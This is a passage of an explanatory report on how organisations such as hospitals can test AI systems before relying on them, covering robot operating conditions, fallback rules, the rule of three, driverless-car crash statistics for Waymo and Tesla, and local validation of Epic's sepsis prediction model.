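Wiesbrock (2026) objects in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that combinatorial tests ignore how often each condition occurs. He imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. The hospital's sixteen trips have the same problem, because the lift is out of service in a quarter of them. If the robot completes twelve of the sixteen, the hospital can't conclude that it will complete 75% of real deliveries.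 The trips are meant to find failures, and estimating a failure rate requires a sample in which each condition occurs as often as it does in real use.

A hospital can also start from the conditions that actually occur in its corridors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this, the share of value combinations in use that are missing from the earlier data. Suppose porters log the five conditions for a fortnight and record 90 of the 160 pairs, including the ten from the demonstration. The demonstration then misses 80 of the 90, or 89%. With this measure, the hospital wastes no effort on combinations that never occur, but a fortnight's log could easily miss a rare event such as a broken lift.

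### What simulation can add

A developer can run thousands of simulated trips overnight, but the results apply to the hospital only as far as the simulated hospital resembles it. In the SAE panel's example of a camera less sharp than the training images, Li and colleagues put the simulation at 1080p and the camera at 800 by 600, which is less than a quarter as many pixels. If both images span the same width of corridor, a drip-stand pole that is 12 pixels wide in training is only 5 pixels wide in use. Li and colleagues write that a model trained on the sharper images will fail with such a camera, which is probably too strong as a general rule, since developers can train models on deliberately degraded images. Without that training, or a test with the real camera, nobody knows whether the robot will see the pole.

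A difference in camera resolution is easy to find because the resolution is on the camera's data sheet. People are harder to simulate. The open-source software used at Tartu lets developers add furniture and people to a simulated hospital, but the people stand still. Valner and colleagues recommend testing first in simulation, then in a similar building and finally in the hospital itself, so that developers can use their limited time on site for problems they can't find elsewhere.

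Ando likewise treats simulation as preparation for field evidence, not a substitute for it. He wants simulators to include network delays, lost data and overheating, and developers to calibrate them partly against field data. The new UN driving rules set strict credibility criteria for virtual test environments, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. A buyer can run a simple version of this check by asking the developer to simulate trips the robot has already made in the building. If the real robot stopped three times and the simulated one never did, the simulator's results for the other thousand combinations are weak evidence.

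### Changing the machine or changing the building

Once the comparison has revealed a gap, the organisation can extend the range of conditions the system can handle or change the site to suit it. If a robot fails in dim corridors, for instance, the developer can train it on night-time images or fit a better camera. Alternatively, the hospital can leave the lights on along the route, though this uses more electricity and may disturb some patients' sleep.

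Organisations often adapt the workplace to the system. *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (Quirke, 2026) describes how the lift maker retrofitted a Swiss hospital so that robots could move laundry, food, equipment and waste around it more easily. Other organisations narrow the task. In the hospital pharmacy described in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, staff pack infusions by ward and enter the destination, and the robot follows a preprogrammed route. The review *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* reports a Mayo Clinic pilot in which a robot carried specimens between an intake area and a sorting area and completed every task without an escort. It also warns that the evidence on such robots is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors, and advises laboratories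 to measure performance themselves.

Robots are going into factories and warehouses first largely because the owners can limit the conditions there. A warehouse manager can mark lanes, fix the lighting, train everyone who enters and keep the public out, but a hospital manager can't control when emergencies happen or train every visitor. Zhao Yuli of Galbot, the firm behind the pharmaceutical warehouse robot, told the Singapore conference that robots do well in known or semi-structured places and struggle in unfamiliar ones. Computer Weekly reports that the company is therefore concentrating on semi-structured places and has more than 1,000 robots at work in China. The engineers on the SAE panel agreed that a system with clear boundaries is easier to validate and govern.

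Narrowing the conditions a system must handle can create problems that a demonstration rarely includes. At Tartu no central system controlled the doors, so the researchers built devices in which a small motor swiped a key card or moved a sheet of plastic in front of a sensor. The devices ran out of power, left the key card exposed and had little protection against hackers. Wiring a controller directly into the door would be sturdier but might break a hospital's security policy. The devices also added to the conditions the site had to meet, because someone now had to charge them and guard the card.

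Much of this work also has to be repeated in each new building. Suthen Thomas Paradatheth, chief technology officer of the delivery and transport company Grab, told the same conference that robots lack software's near-zero marginal cost because each one needs hardware, maintenance and physical integration with a building. Robots can also burden people who never agreed to it. For example, if a hospital reserves one of its four lifts for robots, everyone else has to share the other three.

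Narrowing the approved conditions can even remove the reason for buying the robot. A robot approved only for weekdays from ten to four can work 30 of the week's 168 hours, or 18%. If the hospital wanted it because porters are scarce at night, it won't help with that shortage. A sensible approach is for the hospital to rearrange what it controls, such as lamps, doors and parking places for beds, and to require that the robot can handle what the hospital doesn't control, such as crowds and emergencies.

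### Conditions that nobody listed

Any list of conditions will be incomplete. Nobody writing the table above would think of a burst pipe, a child riding on the robot, or balloons on the ceiling of a children's ward. Li and colleagues accept that listing every scenario in advance is not feasible, and one could conclude that such a list gives false comfort.

The usual reply is that the system must detect when it has left the described conditions and fall back safely. Ando wants a robot in that position to restrict what it does on its own, hand over to a person or move to a state of minimum risk before it harms anyone. The UN driving rules similarly require a vehicle to bring itself to a safe, controlled state if the person who should take over is absent or doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT.

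This reply is stronger if the fallback rules refer to effects rather than causes. The rule "if the robot has made no progress for 30 seconds, return to the last bay and call for help" covers a burst pipe, a parked bed and many things nobody has thought of, so the hospital can plan for the robot getting stuck without predicting why.

But the robot has to detect the problem first, and Ando concedes that AI models may be overconfident outside their competence. A simple sensor or timer can detect some problems without relying on the model's judgement, such as a weak signal, a low battery or a lack of progress. If the model mistakes a glass door for an open corridor, however, nothing inside the model may indicate an error. Each line of the description should therefore name the sensor or person that will detect when the limit has been crossed. Where there is neither, the hospital should either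 prevent the condition, for instance by marking the glass so that the robot's sensors can detect it, or keep the robot out of that area.

The fallback must work when conditions are bad. A robot in a dead spot can't send a message asking for help. A handover needs someone free to take over, and in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, nearly half of the robot trips began when no porter was free. Stopping is also the wrong fallback when the robot is in a lift doorway.

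Ando wants evaluators to measure how quickly a robot detects that it has crossed a boundary and how safely it then reduces its activity. The pharmacy's delivery robot can travel at 2 metres per second, so with a three-second delay it could go six metres before detecting the problem. A hospital can test this by switching off the network halfway along the route, blocking the corridor with a bed or dimming the lights, and recording how long the robot takes to react and where it ends up. It should also count false alarms, because a robot that makes 50 trips a day and stops needlessly on 4% of them needs rescuing twice a day, while at 40% it needs rescuing twenty times and the hospital has to pay for a handler again.

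## Calculating how much trouble-free operation is enough evidence

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot completes twenty trips in its approved conditions and nothing goes wrong. That may not be enough evidence that the robot is reliable, because a robot that fails on one trip in ten has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of producing the same record.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a trip fails. If the trips are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result,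 known as the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure.

For twenty trips without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate, and the exact equation gives 13.9%. The robot's actual failure rate may be far lower, but twenty trips are too few to show that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails | Days of clean trials at 50 trips a day | Failures a day at 10,000 uses |
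|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 6 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 600 | 1 |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure every 20 days for a robot that makes 50 trips a day. A system used 10,000 times a day would fail ten times a day at the same rate, and 3,000 failure-free trials would cover less than a third of one day's use. The same arithmetic limits how rare a fault OpenAI can detect when it simulates a model's deployment before release.

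The hospital should fix the number of trials before it starts. If it plans 3,000 trips, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700, it gives the robot two chances to pass. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trips on average would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. A rule that allows no failures can also reject good robots. A robot that fails once in 10,000 trips is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. If the hospital plans 4,700 trips from the start and allows one failure, that robot passes about 92% of the time.

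### How the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they take place under the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. Trials from a single site can break the first assumption. If one hospital in ten has glass doors that the robot can't see, a developer who runs 3,000 failure-free trips in a hospital without such doors has good evidence about that building, but only one trial for estimating how many hospitals the robot will fail in. Even after failure-free results from twenty randomly chosen hospitals, the robot could still fail in almost 14% of all hospitals.

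Trials that leave out the hard part of the job violate the second assumption. A robot that never fails by day but fails on 1% of its night trips will look perfect in 3,000 daytime trips.

Software updates complicate the calculation because, strictly, each one resets the count of trouble-free trips to zero. A developer that updates the robot monthly gets about 1,500 trips from each version in one hospital, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, but no lower. Counting trips from earlier versions assumes that the update made nothing worse, which is reasonable for a new screen colour but less so for a new navigation model.

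Someone must also notice the failures. If staff report only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### The mileage that RAND calculated

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

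That was the easiest case. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Testing for less serious events takes far less driving. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release.

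Instead, companies began carrying passengers and collected most of the miles that way. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. But that figure applies only if nobody is killed, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to test fatal crashes separately. Other road users were exposed to the cars before anyone could have known the death rate.

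### What driverless services have shown

There is now a great deal of evidence on injuries. By Waymo's count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The published figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

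The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected at human rates. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up about half of the cars' injury crashes. The overall reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated and human crashes, cites an earlier analysis at 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes.

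Waymo produced these numbers itself, but it has to report its crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The most debatable choice is the comparison group, which is all human drivers in the same counties, including drunk and distracted ones, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

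*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. The researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries.

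In San Francisco, the estimated human crash rate depends heavily on the comparison group. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, using the whole urban area, including Oakland, and adding nothing for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below its own estimate of the human rate and about 76% below theirs. For crashes of all severities, however, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

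Some of the study's detailed results are based on too few crashes to be useful. Waymo's cars were in crashes with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers' cars, but there were only three such crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one. In a later, larger count, Waymo reported 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

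Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by 82% too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo took part in that analysis. But NAMIC, an American insurers' association, says its members still lack credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses, according to Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026).

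The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the streets they use. This evidence may not apply elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of its cities has much snow. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe", because a sober, attentive person also beats the average. An operator with a good average can still face vehicle recalls or lose its permit after one terrible crash.

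### Comparing Waymo with Tesla

Teoh and colleagues also warn against applying Waymo's results to other companies. Tesla began running robotaxis without a safety monitor on board in January 2026. In July its head of AI cited more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). By the rule of three, that record supports only a rate below about 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. Human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's service operates, have about 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets. An average driver would have had a 27% chance of covering the same distance without a police-reported crash.

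The word "notable" also did not rule out crashes. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) used reports to NHTSA to count three driverless crashes a month from May to July. By the end of September, the total was 24 in nearly 2 million miles.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Nearly 2 million, to September 2026 |
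| Reported driverless crashes | 372 in 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | 24 in nearly 2 million miles |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 7.4 | About 12 |
| Reporting rule at the time | Any contact | Minimum level of property damage |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 overall, 0.52 in Austin | About 0.5, based on one crash |

On these figures, Tesla reported about 1.6 times as many crashes per mile as Waymo. The true difference may be larger, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025, before any of Tesla's driverless crashes. It may be smaller, because Teoh and colleagues had already removed incidents such as a parking gate touching a car from Waymo's total. With only 24 crashes, chance alone means Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million miles. The injury rate is even less certain, because one injury crash in 2 million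 miles is compatible with both Waymo's rate in Austin and a rate five times as high.

Tesla's mileage grew faster than its crashes, though Motorhead describes the rise to nine crashes in August and six in September as a deterioration. Six to nine of the crashes happened in roughly the first 380,000 miles, a rate of 16 to 24 per million. The rest happened over about 1.6 million miles, a rate of 9 to 11 per million. The newsletter's finding about remote driving is more telling. Tesla has had 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including those with monitors aboard, and in five of them a person was driving the car remotely. In most of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and a third operator, Zoox, describes a remote driver at the controls.

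Headlines based on raw crash counts need the same care. In February, Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's robotaxis, which had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, with two human benchmarks. Their crash rate was about four times the human rate on one benchmark and eight times on the other. If 78% of the 14 crashes were too minor for a person to report, as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, about three remain, or one per 260,000 miles. That is close to Tesla's own figure for human drivers of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. This adjustment probably removes too many of Tesla's crashes, because the newer reporting rule already excludes many trivial contacts.

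*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported in November that Tesla's new robotaxi model had crashed eight times in two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of the crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less, and the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver.

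### When enough trials are out of reach

Few buyers will ever have 50 million miles of operating data, but they can still reject a bad system quickly because frequent failures soon show up. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even if unrealistically hard simulated traffic inflated the crash rate several times over, the system would still crash far more often than human drivers. Trust in a good result would have depended much more on how closely the simulation resembled real streets.

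To judge a system that rarely fails, a hospital can count near misses, such as the robot stopping a few inches from a patient. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a useful count may take weeks instead of years. The method assumes that the ratio between mild and serious events is known and stable, which Waymo's data show can be wrong. In its benchmark for human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were about three. The ratio overestimated the harm in this case, but it would underestimate the harm from a robot that rarely brushes against anyone yet doesn't stop when a patient has fallen in front of it.

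Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see whether the safeguards work. Suppose 3,000 clean trips have shown that the robot strands a blood sample less than once in 1,000 trips. The hospital then deliberately strands the robot 300 times, and each time an alarm brings a porter before the sample spoils. By the rule of three, the alarm fails in less than one in 100 strandings. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one spoiled sample in 100,000 trips. To show that directly, the hospital would need 300,000 clean trips, which would take more than 16 years at 50 a day.

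The multiplication is valid only if the alarm is no more likely to fail when the robot is really stranded than in a staged test. If both use the same wireless network, one dead spot can strand the robot and silence the alarm, and the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. The staged faults must also resemble real ones. Waymo used a related method when it simulated human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. Waymo reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

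If the hospital can't show that failures are rare enough, it can make them less harmful by limiting the robot's speed. A robot moving at half a metre per second has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at two metres per second. The crash reports support the general idea that lower speeds reduce harm. Teoh and colleagues judged 14% of crashes serious enough to report when the automated car was standing still, and 43% when it was moving at 11 to 44 miles per hour. The speed limit has to hold whatever the AI model does, so a separate, simpler device should enforce it. A speed limit doesn't prevent harms that don't depend on speed, such as delivering the wrong patient's blood.

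If the hospital approves the robot for only one daytime route, it can collect representative trips much more easily than it could across the whole building at all hours. It still needs 3,000 trouble-free trips to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The result applies only if staff keep the robot on that route after the trial, and any extension needs new trials.

Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence and a pass mark to each. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a system is ready for the road, and later checks that process against its crash statistics. This partly addresses the problem with updates, because Waymo evaluates each new software version before release, while its crash rates pool many versions.

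A safety case is sound only if it lists all the important hazards and its smaller claims together establish the main one. The people who write it usually want the system approved, so they may not look very hard for gaps. The hospital could ask an engineer with no stake in the purchase to look for one event, such as a power cut or a network failure, that would defeat two of the safeguards at once.

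## Checking accuracy on the organisation's own cases

A hospital can judge a robot that delivers blood samples by counting the late or failed deliveries. Software that scans patients' records for early signs of a disease is harder to judge, because it can miss a sick patient or raise a false alarm, and how often it does each depends on the patients. A developer may measure its software honestly on thousands of cases and still publish an accuracy figure that is wrong for the patients at the hospital that buys it.

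### Why rare conditions produce so many false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the software raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it does not. A nurse who sees an alert needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. This value depends on the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the patients the software checks.

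Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the developer tests it on 10,000 records, half of them from patients with the disease. It raises 4,500 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alerts are correct. Now suppose a hospital uses the same software on 10,000 patients, of whom 2%, or 200, have the disease. It correctly flags 180 of them, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which adds 490 false alerts. Only about 27% of its alerts are correct in this hospital.

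| Base rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At a base rate of 2%, the specificity would have to rise to 98.2% for half the alerts to be correct. The share of patients the software classifies correctly is an even worse guide. That share is 94.9% in the hospital with the 2% base rate, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly.

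Developers often have a good reason to use half-and-half test sets, because positive cases of a rare disease are scarce. But a buyer has to know the proportion of positive cases. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis, lists dataset balancing and disease frequency among the factors that strongly influence reported performance. The same arithmetic applies to a warehouse camera checking for damaged parcels or office software checking for fraudulent invoices.

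A different base rate is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the cases a developer built or tested a system on and the cases it is used on. Other forms also change the sensitivity and specificity. In a hospital full of very ill patients, for example, many have abnormal test results for reasons unrelated to the disease the system is meant to detect. Shift also happens within one hospital over time. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had cancelled operations and had fewer patients.

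### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Each hospital sets a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

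Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If two patients with sepsis score 30 and 8, and three without it score 10, 5 and 2, there are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

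If every score at a second hospital were twice as high, the AUC would still be 0.83 because the order would be the same. But a threshold of 8, which gave two correct alerts and one false one at the first hospital, would give two false ones at the second. A good AUC shows that some threshold may work well, but a hospital can't use it to work out which one, or how many alerts to expect.

Outside researchers obtained much lower figures than Epic's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of version 1 covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The combined AUC was 0.65, and individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. One of the three studies, which covered nine hospitals, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had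 cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

The best-known of the three studies appeared in 2021 and covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model's AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Tech Brew (2021) reported the AUC as the model being correct 63% of the time, which readers could easily mistake for the share of alerts that were right.

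According to Tech Brew, Epic replied that the study lacked the validation and tuning that should come before deployment. Hospitals should do both, but the most obvious kind of tuning, moving the threshold, can't raise an AUC. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it measured how well the model predicted the sepsis clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

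The timing matters because version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score may rise and trigger an alert that is correct but useless. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect across 77,582 stays at the same hospital by changing which predictions counted.

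| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Only those before staff had also ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered something relevant before the patient met the formal definition. Early predictions also have less data, which may explain part of the fall. Either way, doctors who didn't yet suspect sepsis could learn almost nothing from the score. The alerts were similarly late in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median warning time was zero minutes and that half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

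### What changed with the second version

Epic began work on version 2 of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ failure and suspected infection, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can retune version 2 on their own records.

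In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold for each site at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
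| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per true case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts to evaluate per true case, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and that accuracy largely held up. This version also beat version 1 at every site. When Wong and colleagues counted only the time before clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03.

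The thresholds and the workload were much less consistent. Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The last two rows count every score above the threshold as an alert, and the model produces a score every 15 minutes, so one patient can account for many alerts. Hospitals can reduce the repetition by muting alerts for some hours, but most of the remaining alerts will still be false.

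MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than at Oregon because MetroHealth's base rate of sepsis was lower. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have sepsis.

The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without having had a blood count, because Version 2 can't give reliable scores that early without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If the software can't help any of them, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

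Epic cited this study in response to the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues, which Epic said mostly covered first-generation models. According to TechTarget, it added that hospitals can now adapt the model to their own patients to account for differences between sites. Epic's objection to the pooled figure is fair for version 2. But all four health systems had already retuned the model, and their thresholds still ranged from 14 to 37. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, compared with 95 using version 2.

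### Choosing what to count

A hospital that tests such software has to decide what counts as a case of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 stays and visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. A hospital could therefore report considerably better results by choosing the definition after the test.

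The hospital should use the definition closest to the event that staff want to act on, and choose it before seeing any results. Even a careful definition can miss cases. Sepsis-3, as these studies applied it, requires someone to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed are therefore counted as not having sepsis, even though an alert would help them most.

The unit of counting can matter even more than the definition. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local retuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first counted by stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every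 true one. This method ignores any false alerts that a patient with sepsis triggered earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, so they had less time to trigger a false alert.

The researchers then measured accuracy for each prediction. Each hour they took a patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, it fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They attribute this drop to early false alerts, which can suppress the true alert in patients who later develop sepsis.

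Counting by prediction is closer to what nurses experience, but it doesn't always give such poor results. Using retuned models, Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 over the same eight hours, and Wong and colleagues obtained 0.75 to 0.86 over four. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which may be a harder test because it compares patients at the same point in their stay. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap retuning would close. A hospital should report both counts and account for any muting it plans to use.

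The hospital also needs enough sick patients in its test. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the 95% margin of error with n sick patients is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n). With 100 sick patients, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way. To reduce it to five points, the hospital needs about 370 sick patients, which at a base rate of 2% means testing around 18,500 patients in total. Even a test on 10,000 patients may therefore include too few sick ones to show how many the software misses.

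Retuning requires still more data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for version 2, as Patel and colleagues note, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. Before retuning, it helps to identify the problem. If the software ranks patients well but raises too many alerts, a higher threshold may be enough, provided the hospital can accept more missed cases. If it ranks them poorly, changing the threshold won't help, and the hospital has to retune the model or reject it. As with any update, the hospital must test a retuned model again, using later cases that were not used in the retuning.

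### From old records to silent running

Local validation means measuring a system's performance on the deployer's own cases before anyone relies on it. It usually begins with old records, which are quick to process. The next step is silent running, in which the system processes live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes the method as forward-looking testing in the intended setting without affecting patient care.

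A hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Write down who will receive an alert, what that person will do, how much warning they need and how many false alerts they can handle for each true one.
2. Fix the definition of a case and the units of counting. Write the query that finds cases in the records, then have clinicians check a random sample by hand. Mass General Brigham's team checked 35 records.
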